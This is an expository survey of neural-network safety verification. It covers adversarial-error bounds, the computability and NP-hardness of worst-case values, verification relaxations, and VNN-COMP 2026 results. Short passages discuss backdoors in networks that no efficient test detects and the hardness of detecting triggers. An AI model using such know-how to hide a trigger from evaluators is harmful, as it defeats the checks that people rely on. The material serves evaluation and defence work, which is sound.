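Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give the best reply to the objection about real data in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They added Gaussian noise to a real image. Nobody knows the distribution of natural images, but the noisy versions of one image follow a Gaussian distribution by construction, so the inequality applies exactly. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value and the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy versions wrong, the median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

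With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise typically moves the image by 5.54, more than 20 times as far. Ford and colleagues measured distances close to the bound for five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The match was much closer than the one Fawzi and colleagues found with their generator.

The theorem applies to the noisy versions, not the original image. For original images, Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the distance expected if the decision boundary were flat. However, they observed this in particular networks, and a network trained to resist attacks on MNIST was an exception. They also assume that the noise doesn't change the correct label.

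Accuracy under noise is easy to measure, so "Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise" recommends it as a check on claimed defences. Several published defences had only made errors harder for standard attacks to find, and none of those tested improved accuracy under noise. This is probably the most useful form of the argument for an evaluator, because it needs no assumption about how natural images are distributed.

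### A claim that safe approximators are impossible

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, makes the much stronger claim that any useful function from a universal approximator has catastrophic points almost everywhere, so perfect control is impossible. A universal approximator is a family of functions, such as neural networks of every size, that can approximate any continuous function on a compact set as closely as we like.

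The argument depends on the preprint's definition of a catastrophic point as a singularity, where a function's derivatives change abruptly. In networks built from units that compute max(0, ·), these are the points where a unit switches on or off. Yao assumes that such points produce large changes in behaviour, but never defines harm, and only sketches the proofs of some theorems.

Whether a system has singularities does not determine whether h exceeds τ. The small network max(0, 2x + 1) has a harmless singularity at x = −0.5, where its graph bends. The output there is 0, and moving x by 0.001 changes it by at most 0.002. A system can also be harmful without having a singularity. A classifier that gives every image the same scores, with 2 always highest, is smooth but misreads every 8.

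The preprint's numbers confirm that the criterion measures something else. For a network with two inputs, Yao calculates a maximum safe complexity (the number of neurons or parameters) of about 0.000028. A network with a single neuron has about 36,000 times that complexity. Every network fails the test, whether or not it does any harm, so failing is no evidence of harm (the likelihood ratio is 1).

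The mathematics also has problems. Yao cites Whitney's theorem for the claim that almost every smooth function has singularities densely packed throughout its domain. Whitney's 1955 theorem implies nearly the opposite for maps from the plane to the plane. A typical map's only singularities are folds along curves and cusps at isolated points. Universal approximation is also a property of a whole family of networks, which can approximate both harmful and harmless functions, so it does not determine which kind a particular trained network computes.

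Yao accepts that networks are useful in practice and that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, because real data occupy a thin part of the input space. The preprint also cites adversarial examples as evidence. These show empirically that many trained networks are unstable, but they do not prove that useful networks must be.

### Prompts and backdoors

Theorists have proved that, in idealised language models, some prompt can bring back a behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) reports a proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain a backdoor (a hidden way to control its behaviour) that no efficient test can detect.

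### Claims that an error rate can refute

An evaluator can use the Gaussian inequality to reject some safety claims without running an attack. Suppose a developer reports that a classifier gets 0.1% of Gaussian inputs wrong and that only a tenth of inputs are within a distance of 3.09 of an error. These claims cannot both be true, because an error rate of 0.1% means that at least half of inputs are within that distance.

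The same formula gives the highest average error rate, μ, at which a claim of robustness can be true. If the claim is that at most half of the inputs lie within r of an error, μ can be no higher than Φ(−r). If the claim is that at most 1% do, the limit is Φ(−2.33 − r).

| Distance r | Highest error rate if at most half of inputs are within r of an error | Highest error rate if at most 1% are |
|---|---|---|
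| 1 | 16% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 5 in 100 million |
| 5.5 | 2 in 100 million | 2.5 in 10^15 |

In 3,072 dimensions, a distance of 5.5 is about a tenth of the typical input length. A developer who wants 99% of inputs to be at least that far from any error needs an error rate of at most 2.5 in 10^15, which is much too low to confirm by testing random inputs.

Meeting these limits does not certify a system, because the inequality gives only the smallest possible fraction of inputs near an error. Suppose two classifiers both have an error rate of 0.1%. One errs on a half-space, and half of its inputs are more than 3.09 from any error. The other errs whenever the first number in the input falls in one of a series of bands that are 0.0002 wide and start 0.2 apart, so every input is within 0.1 of an error. An evaluator who knows only the error rate and the inequality cannot tell which classifier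 the developer has built.

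## Whether the worst-case value can be computed

A network's weights determine its worst-case value M, so an evaluator who has them has all the information needed to calculate M. But a computer may be able to calculate M without being able to calculate an input that reaches it, and either calculation may take too long to be useful.

### Calculating M to any accuracy

A number is computable if some program can print it to any desired accuracy. A function h on [0,1] is computable if some program can calculate h(x) to any desired accuracy from sufficiently good approximations of x. Brattka's post *Limit computable maximum* (2021), on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, states the classical result that every computable function on [0,1] has a computable maximum. Moody's earlier post of the same title (2021) approximates the maximum by testing ever denser sets of points, which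 by itself does not bound the remaining error.

The program for h supplies the missing limit. Suppose we run it to compute h(x) to within δ, giving it the binary digits of x one at a time. It stops after finitely many digits, and its answer is within δ of the score of every input that starts with those digits. Because [0,1] is compact, some number n of digits is enough for every input, and a computer can find such an n by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. The computer then runs the program on all 2^n strings of n digits, and the largest answer is within δ of M.

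The fan theorem justifies the step from "finitely many digits are enough for each input" to "the same number of digits, n, is enough for every input". According to nLab, the theorem is equivalent to the statement that every continuous function on [0,1] is uniformly continuous, so constructive mathematicians who reject the theorem cannot take this step for every continuous function.

### Worst inputs that no program can print

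In 1955 Andrzej Grzegorczyk asked whether every computable function on [0,1] reaches its maximum at a computable input. As Brattka recounts, Daniel Lacombe in 1957 and Ernst Specker in 1959 showed that some do not.

To build such a function, we list all programs that might print a number in [0,1] and run them side by side. Whenever the nth program has printed its number accurately enough, we place an open interval of length 2^−(n+1) around that number. The intervals cover every computable number in [0,1], because some program prints each one. But their total length is at most 1/2, so they miss part of [0,1]. We then start with the constant function 1 and, for the kth interval found, subtract a triangular dip that is 2^−k deep in the middle and zero outside the interval. The result is computable, because the dips after the kth add up to at most 2^−k and a program can ignore them at that accuracy.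 Every computable input lies in a dip and scores below 1, while the inputs that the intervals miss score exactly 1. So M = 1, and no program can print an input that reaches it. With τ = 1, a function of this kind also makes the margin result false in the Russian school.

Computable functions with no computable worst input are unusual. *Cheap Non-standard Analysis and Computability* (2018) proves that an isolated maximum point of a computable function is computable. A function with no computable worst input must therefore have infinitely many worst inputs, each with others arbitrarily close to it. Brattka adds that at least one of these is always "almost computable", meaning that the halting problem for programs that can consult it is no harder than for ordinary programs.

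An evaluator loses nothing by this, because the procedure that calculates M to within δ also finds a string of digits whose inputs all score at least M − 2δ. A program can therefore always print an input that is nearly the worst. If M is greater than τ, repeating the procedure with smaller and smaller δ eventually finds an input that scores above τ.

### A worst input that jumps

The worst input can jump when a parameter changes slightly, as in the earlier example w(2x − 1), and this raises a more practical difficulty. Let h(x) = a × sin x on [0, 2π], where a is a fixed number. The maximum is |a|, and anyone who knows a to within δ also knows |a| to within δ. But the worst input is π/2 if a is positive and 3π/2 if a is negative, and if a is 0, every input is equally bad.

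Suppose a program receives better and better approximations of a and has to print a worst input to within 1. It cannot wait for the approximations to settle the sign of a, because a may be 0, so at some point it must print an answer while they are still consistent with a = 0. No answer is within 1 of both π/2 and 3π/2, and the next approximation may show that a has the wrong sign for the answer already printed. For each particular a there is a computable worst input, unlike in Lacombe's and Specker's examples, but no single program finds one for every a. When a is small, a wrong choice changes the score little. With a = 0.001, the two candidates score 0.001 and −0.001.

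The same family shows that a computer may be unable to compare M with a threshold τ even when it can calculate M to any accuracy. If τ = 0, the system passes only when a is exactly 0, so knowing that |a| is below 10^−100 is not enough to decide whether it passes. If M differs from τ, a sufficiently accurate calculation shows which is larger, so the problem arises only when they are equal. An evaluator can avoid it by accepting either verdict when M is within a small tolerance of τ.

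Vasco Brattka shows that finding a worst input from a description of a continuous function is equivalent in difficulty to weak Kőnig's lemma, the principle that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each fork has an infinite path. His *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) traces the study of computability in analysis back to Émile Borel and to Alan Turing, who had computable real numbers in mind when he introduced his machine.

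### The cost of a grid

If a function h has a known Lipschitz constant L, we can calculate how many tests guarantee a given accuracy. Let X be the cube [0,1]^d, so each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that changing every number by at most r changes h by at most L × r. We divide each side of the cube into k equal parts, which gives k^d cells. We then test the centre of each cell and call the highest score G.

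Every input x lies in some cell, and each of its numbers differs from that of the cell's centre c by at most 1/(2k). So h(x) ≤ h(c) + L/(2k) ≤ G + L/(2k). Because G is itself the score of an input,

G ≤ M ≤ G + L/(2k).

The spike that more than 2,000 tests missed in an earlier example has L = 10,000 and d = 1, so 50,000 tests are enough to find its height to within 0.1.

With L = 10 and an error of at most 0.1, k must be 50. That means 2,500 tests for d = 2 and about 3.1 × 10^8 for d = 5, which a computer can manage if each test is quick. For d = 3,072, as in a small colour image, the number of tests is about 10^5219. If X is restricted to small changes, with each number moving by at most 8/255 in either direction, four cells per side are enough, but there are still more than 10^1849 cells.

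An evaluator who knows only L and the scores needs at least 50^d tests to guarantee a bracket for M narrower than 0.1, however the tests are chosen. Suppose that fewer than 50^d tests have been run and all have scored 0. Then some cell of the grid contains no test. The function may be 0 everywhere, or it may rise to 0.1 at the centre of that cell and fall back to 0 at its edges, which is compatible with L = 10. The scores are identical in both cases, so the bracket has to include both 0 and 0.1. To narrow it further, the evaluator needs more information about the function, such as the network's weights.

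Even in one dimension, each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the size of the grid by ten. In the early 1980s, Ker-I Ko and Harvey Friedman studied whether other methods could avoid this growth. Their question involves two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains those that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

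Friedman considered functions h that a program can evaluate in time polynomial in the number of digits. He proved in 1984 that the running maximum, the highest value of h on [0, x] as a function of x, can always be computed in polynomial time too if and only if P = NP. The difficulty arises because, with n digits, h can have 2^n separate spikes on [0,1], and each spike can represent one possible solution of a puzzle.

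### A network that encodes a logic puzzle

If a neural network has rational weights and ReLU units, which compute max(0, ·), both M and a witness can be computed exactly. On any input, each unit is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the input, and standard methods can quickly find its maximum over the inputs that produce that pattern. M is the largest of these maxima. But a network with 100 units can have up to 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30.

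Wurm's construction shows why we should not expect a much faster general method. It starts from a 3-CNF formula, a list of clauses that each join three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, meaning the problem is in NP and a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

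Take the formula with three variables and these m = 3 clauses:

1. a or b or c
2. not-a or not-b or c
3. not-a or b or not-c

The network has one input z for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It computes 2z − 1 for the variable and 1 − 2z for its negation, and limits both results to the range from 0 to 1. For each clause, it adds the values of the three literals and reduces any total above 1 to 1. The output is the sum of these clause values. Two ReLU units are enough to limit a number s to the range from 0 to 1, because the limited value equals max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1). For n variables and m clauses, the network needs 4n + 2m + 1 units, which is 19 here.

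| Input (a, b, c) | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every input number is 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses. Inputs with numbers in between cannot give a higher output, because rounding every number above 0.5 up to 1 and every other number down to 0 never lowers the output. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals had the value 0 before rounding, so the clause contributed nothing. Every other clause contributed at most 1 before rounding and contributes exactly 1 after. So M is the largest number of clauses that any single assignment makes true. It equals m if the formula is satisfiable and is at most m − 1 otherwise.

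The first row of the table shows that M = 3 in the example. An unsatisfiable formula can be built from the eight possible clauses that contain each of a, b and c once, either negated or not. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so m = 8 but M = 7.

It is easy to prove that M exists for such a network, since M is a whole number between 0 and m. But if an evaluator sets τ = m − 1, the network is acceptable exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for calculating M on every ReLU network would therefore decide satisfiability quickly, and P would equal NP. A fast method for estimating M with an error below 1/2 would have the same consequence.

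A method for calculating M would also find a witness. One can fix the first input number at 0 and calculate the maximum again, keeping the 0 if the maximum has not fallen and changing it to 1 otherwise. Doing this for each variable in turn produces an input that reaches M after n further calculations. For this network, the witness is therefore only slightly harder to find than the value, whereas for a × sin x only the value is easy to calculate.

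Katz and colleagues (2017) and Ruan and colleagues (2018) claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, credit the proof to a 2021 paper by two of them, Sälzer and Lange. That proof also translates formulas into networks, but it adds parts that detect inputs other than 0 and 1 and requires those parts to output 0. Wurm's network doesn't need them, because inputs between 0 and 1 never do better than the same inputs rounded to 0 or 1.

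Deciding whether some input scores above τ is NP-complete. If such an input exists, anyone who is given it can check it by running the network once. Deciding whether every input scores at most τ is co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most experts doubt, some true claims of this second kind have no polynomial-length proof in any proof system whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time. Proving that a network is safe may therefore take a very long proof, even though a single input is enough to show that a network is unsafe.

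### Approximate answers

An evaluator might be satisfied with a rough value of M. For Wurm's network, a rough value can be found without any search if each clause contains three different variables. A random assignment makes such a clause false with probability 1/8, so on average it satisfies 7m/8 of the m clauses. The best assignment does at least as well, so 7m/8 ≤ M ≤ m.

Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that narrowing this bracket is hard. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) states his theorem for formulas whose clauses all have exactly three literals. For every fixed ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish a satisfiable formula of this kind from one in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

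Suppose a fast method always returned an estimate between c × M and M, for some fixed c above 7/8. Choose ε smaller than c − 7/8. If the formula is satisfiable, M = m and the estimate is at least c × m. If no assignment satisfies more than a share 7/8 + ε of the clauses, the estimate is at most (7/8 + ε) × m, which is less than c × m. Comparing the estimate with c × m would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula, so calculating such an estimate is NP-hard.

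The number 7/8 depends on where we put the zero of the harm score. If we subtract 7m/8 from the output, M becomes m/8 for a satisfiable formula and at most εm for a formula of the other kind. The same argument then works for any positive c, provided we choose ε small enough. So it is NP-hard even to guarantee an estimate of at least one thousandth of M. This version is closer to actual safety claims, in which a score of 0 often marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

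### Rounded arithmetic

Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification is still NP-complete on actual hardware, even though there are only finitely many inputs. Their result applies when the weights are already in a fixed format and the claim consists of linear conditions on inputs and outputs. The proof can reuse the earlier translation from formulas, because that translation uses only the weights 0, 1 and 1/2, which any reasonable number format can represent exactly. The format also has to hold sums as large as the number of clauses, which takes few bits.

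Henzinger and colleagues had earlier proved that verification with rounding is PSPACE-hard, which suggested that rounding makes verification harder than NP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory but possibly exponential time. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the language in which claims are written. Henzinger and colleagues allowed claims about individual bits of the inputs and outputs, and they specified the number format separately from the network. A format width of 1,000,000 then takes seven digits to write but represents a million bits of storage. If the network is already in its final format, the problem is NP-complete even for claims about individual bits. With a separate format, verifying such claims is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, while verifying claims made of linear conditions remains NP-complete.

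For the usual kind of claim, accounting for rounding does not put the problem in a higher complexity class, which is moderately good news for an evaluator. A tool that handles rounding may still be much slower in practice.

### Random noise in the weights

The network that encodes a formula looks contrived, and training would be unlikely to produce such neatly aligned weights. Perhaps small random changes to the weights would remove whatever makes the worst-case value hard to compute. A similar idea explains why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some artificial problems. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2004 that small random changes to any linear optimisation problem make the expected running time polynomial.

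Soltanalian proves that this explanation cannot work for every ReLU network. The theorem covers verifiers that are sound (they never accept a false claim) and complete (they always reach an answer given enough time). An adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005. No sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every choice of network, unless randomised programs can solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

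The proof uses a network with one hidden layer in which each true clause adds 1/3 to the output. If there are m clauses and every assignment makes at least u of them false, with u as large as possible, the maximum output is (m − u)/3. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish u = 0 from u ≥ m/10. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second, so a threshold of 19m/60 separates them by at least m/60 on each side. The noise also changes the output in proportion to m, but at this noise level the change is almost always smaller than that margin. The probability that it alters the correct verdict is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.0003 for 64 clauses.

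The size of the margin matters because a satisfiable formula and one with a single unavoidable false clause differ by only 1/3 in this network, however many clauses they have, and noise in enough weights would hide that difference. In one experiment, Soltanalian compared networks made of 1 to 128 copies of an eight-clause block. When the margin grew with the number of copies, the noise level at which half of the networks still had a guaranteed verdict stayed near 0.0011. When the margin did not grow, that level fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085.

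The paper is a recent technical report whose author made substantial use of language models to explore proofs and draft the text, so the longer estimates deserve independent checking. The formula for the maximum is easier to trust because it agreed with an exact optimiser on 18 random formulas, apart from rounding errors.

### Backdoors and uncertain weights

Some questions about a trained system are probably harder than finding its worst input. One is whether an image classifier has a backdoor trigger, which is a patch of pixels such that every image containing it receives a chosen class. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems of the form "there is a p such that for all x". A verifier that checks one patch at a time handles only the "for all" part. Unless two complexity classes that most experts believe to be different are equal, no method that makes polynomially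 many calls to such a verifier can always determine whether a trigger exists. Wurm's result concerns the hardest networks, whereas the cryptographic result on undetectable backdoors concerns networks in which somebody has deliberately planted one.

The proof requires each pixel of the trigger to take one of finitely many values. If pixels can take any real value, an attacker can set a variable's input to 0.5, which makes both the variable and its negation false. One of Wurm's example networks has no trigger made of 0s and 1s, but 0.5 works as a trigger. Many detection tools follow gradients, so they search over continuous values. Wurm suggests that this may be why they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted, but does not test the idea on real tools.

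The problem also changes when the weights are uncertain, as in analog chips, where each stored weight may differ slightly from its intended value. An evaluator then wants to know whether any weights within the tolerance, together with any allowed input, can produce an unsafe output. The unknown weights multiply the unknown outputs of earlier units, so the conditions are no longer linear. Wurm proves that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems are at least as hard as any problem in NP. The result holds even when the tolerance shrinks as the network grows, and even for networks whose units only pass on their weighted sums, which are easy to verify when the weights are known exactly. It assumes that some weights are used in two places, as is common in image networks.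 Wurm leaves open the case where every weight is used only once.

| Question about a ReLU network | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does some input score above τ? | NP-complete |
| Do all inputs score at most τ? | co-NP-complete |
| Does raising one chosen input number never lower the output? | co-NP-complete |
| Does some trigger from a finite set force one class on all inputs? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can every input be misclassified after a small change? | One level above co-NP at most; exact difficulty unknown |
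| Can some weights within tolerance and some input give an unsafe output? | ∃ℝ-complete |

The third question matters for systems such as credit scoring, where a risk score should not fall when a risk factor rises. It has the same complexity as ordinary verification, so existing verifiers can answer it once someone translates the claim into their format. The fifth question is whether a network is robust at no input, which successful attacks on sampled images can suggest but not prove. Wurm's preprint and Soltanalian's report both include arguments drafted with a language model, though Wurm checked every proof.

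### Why practical cases may still be easy

The main reply to these results is that they concern the worst network of each size, while an evaluator has one particular network. NP-hardness cannot show that this network is hard to verify, because for any single network a trivial program with the correct M written into it prints the right answer. The theorems rule out only a fast method that works for every network, and only if the standard assumptions about P and NP are true. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use solvers on industrial formulas with very large numbers of variables.

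Soltanalian accepts this point and lists several properties that may make verification fast. Three of them are easy to explain:

- If raising any input number never lowers h, the worst input is the one with every number at its upper limit, and a single test finds it.
- If only a few units can switch between on and off within X, there are few patterns to check. With ten such units there are at most 2^10 = 1,024, however large the rest of the network is.
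- If there are few input numbers, the maximum lies at one of relatively few corners. For a network with one hidden layer of 32 units and three input numbers, Soltanalian had to check only 8,436 candidate points, although 32 units have about 4 billion on-off patterns.

The second property may help explain why the exact solver mentioned earlier finished on robustly trained networks but not on ordinarily trained ones. In some networks, but not others, most units stay fixed on or off across a small neighbourhood of an image. Developers can choose training methods with this in mind, and they have no reason to build a network that encodes a difficult formula.

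This reply is weaker when the evaluator did not choose the network. Someone who wants to hide a bad input may make the network hard to verify. An evaluator also usually cannot tell in advance whether a network will be easy to verify. The complexity theorems do not classify individual networks, and running time on small examples may not predict running time on large ones. If a complete verifier has run for a week without an answer, the network may be safe but hard to verify, or it may have a bad input that the verifier has not found.

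The theorems also allow for a verifier that answers "unknown" whenever it cannot find a proof quickly. Such a verifier is sound and can run in polynomial time on every network, but it fails to certify some safe networks.

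## Proving an upper bound on the worst case

A verifier certifies a network on X by proving that M is at most some number U, where U ≤ τ. If the smallest U it can prove is above τ, it may have to answer "unknown". *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth et al., 2018) treats verification this way, as a search for an upper bound on the largest violation of a property.

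Most methods obtain U from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. Extra possibilities never lower a maximum, so the relaxation's maximum is an upper bound on M.

### A network with two units

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. Let X be [−1, 1] and let the harm score be the output, so M = 1. With τ = 1.5, the network is safe, but some methods cannot prove it.

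Interval propagation replaces each number in the calculation with a range that contains it. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This gives U = 2, which is above τ. The bound is loose because the method does not account for the two units sharing an input. ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1, where ReLU(−x) is 0.

The triangle relaxation keeps that connection. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

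y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last condition keeps the output on or below the straight line between the two ends of the unit's graph, and the three conditions enclose a triangle. Here l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so their outputs are at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for every x, so U = 1.

Splitting X at 0 also lowers the interval bound U to 1 on both halves. On [−1, 0] the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, and on [0, 1] the first outputs at most 1 and the second 0. Splitting at a point s gives U = 1 + |s|, which is low enough for τ = 1.5 only if s is between −0.5 and 0.5.

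A Lipschitz constant also gives an upper bound, because the output cannot rise by more than the constant times the distance moved. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* that multiplying the constants of the separate layers is fast but loose. In this network, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and neither number changes by more than x does, so its constant is 1. The final sum can change by twice as much as either term, so its constant is 2, and the product is 2. The output is 0 at x = 0 and no input is further than 1 from there, so U = 2. The network's true Lipschitz constant is 1, which would give U = 1.

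| Method | U | Verdict for τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 2 | Unknown |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 2 | Unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | 1 | Safe |
| Interval propagation after a split at 0 | 1 | Safe |

Dvijotham and colleagues use a further method, which penalizes breaking the connection between the units. A simplified version lets the units' inputs z₁ and z₂ vary independently between −1 and 1, and adds μ(x − z₁) + μ(−x − z₂) to the output, for some fixed μ between 0 and 1. In the real network z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, so the added terms are zero, and the maximum of the new expression is at least M. The x terms cancel, and each unit contributes at most the larger of μ and 1 − μ, so U is twice that number.

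Setting μ = 0 gives the interval bound of 2, and μ = 0.5 gives a bound of 1. Every value in between also gives a valid bound, so a computer can improve μ step by step and stop as soon as U is low enough. Here it can stop at μ = 0.25, where U = 1.5.

### Limits of interval analysis

Developers often train networks so that interval bounds become tight. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that this cannot fully succeed, even for three labelled points on a line. For any ReLU network that classifies the points, whatever its size and layout, interval analysis fails to prove at least one of the robustness claims that a perfect classifier would satisfy.

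The theorem covers claims about regions that come arbitrarily close to one another. For networks with one hidden layer, the limit applies even to regions with gaps between them. In one example, the points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must give the right label everywhere within a distance α of each point. Interval analysis cannot prove this for any network with one hidden layer when there are at least 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5, the proof is impossible for 9 or more points, although gaps of width 1 separate the regions. Some networks with one hidden layer are robust on these points, so the failure is due to the method of proof.

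Mirman and colleagues offer these results to explain why image classifiers have low certified accuracy. At the time, the best methods could certify about 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, while ordinary networks classified over 95% correctly. However, the three-point theorem guarantees only one unprovable claim and gives no estimate of how many images are affected. An earlier theorem by the same three researchers shows, more encouragingly, that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. Neither limit applies once a verifier splits the input set or uses a tighter relaxation.

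### Linear bound propagation

The triangle relaxation is not always exact. The network t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. If X is again [−1, 1] and τ is 0.6, the network is safe because M = 0.5, which is below τ.

Linear bound propagation calculates U in four steps:

1. Find a range for the input of each unit. Here the ranges are [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 0.5], so both units can be on or off.
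2. For each such unit, choose one straight line above its graph and one below. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.
3. Work backwards from the output. Replace a unit by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative, until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Maximise the resulting linear function by setting each input to its upper or lower limit.

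For this network, the third step gives

t(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)x.

With α = 0 the maximum on X is 1, no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it is 3. With α = 0.25 the x term vanishes and U = 0.75, the lowest value that any slope gives. The full triangle relaxation can't improve on this. Because every slope is valid, a program can adjust the slopes by gradient methods without risking a false bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this on GPUs for networks with many kinds of layer.

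### Branch and bound and integer programming

Since 0.75 is above τ = 0.6, linear bound propagation alone cannot certify t. Branch and bound continues by dividing the problem:

1. Calculate U for the whole of X, and stop if it is at most τ.
2. Search for an input that scores above τ, and stop if there is one.
3. Otherwise, split the problem, either by cutting X or by considering separately the inputs for which a chosen unit is on and those for which it is off.
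4. Calculate U for each part and discard every part where it is at most τ.
5. Repeat on the remaining parts until none is left, a witness turns up or time runs out.

For t, splitting on the first unit is enough. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0, so the second unit is also off and the output is 0. If the first unit is on, it outputs exactly x, and the lower line with slope 0.5 for the second unit gives an upper bound of x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 on the network's output. Both values are below τ, so the network is safe. The input x = 0.5 scores 0.5, which matches the upper bound, so M is exactly 0.5.

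A ReLU network has finitely many on-off patterns, and the maximum for each is easy to find, so the procedure must eventually end.

Mixed-integer programming uses inequalities to express the same choices. Each undecided unit gets a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Adding the conditions y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) to y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z forces y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which reproduces the triangle relaxation.

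For t, that first step gives 0.75, at x = 0.5 with a = 0.75 for the first unit. Since a must be a whole number, the solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1 and obtains 0 and 0.5, as before. Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that such solvers settle many cases in reasonable time even though the general problem is NP-hard.

All these methods are sound in exact arithmetic. Interval and linear bound propagation are incomplete, because they never find a proof for some safe networks. Integer programming and branch and bound on the units are complete for ReLU networks, but they can also stop without an answer if they have a time limit.

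### The 2026 verification competition

The best evidence of what verifiers can do in practice comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, which all have equal weight, and the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

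The regular track had 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, ahead of Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). Of the 3,373 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, refuted 1,182, left 208 unsolved and got one wrong. It settled every instance in 13 benchmarks. The table shows its results on three of those 13 and on the other 11.

| Benchmark | Parameters; numbers per input | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
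|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000; 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000; 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million; 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 1.7 million; 12,000 | 14 | 45 | 0 (1 wrong) |
| Generated road images (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million; 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Camera movements (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million; 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
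| Power grids (ml4acopf) | 4,000–680,000; 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | Not clearly stated; 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million; 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Challenging certified training | Not stated; small photographs | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million; 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CORA | 0.6–1.1 million; 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million; 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
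| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000; 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

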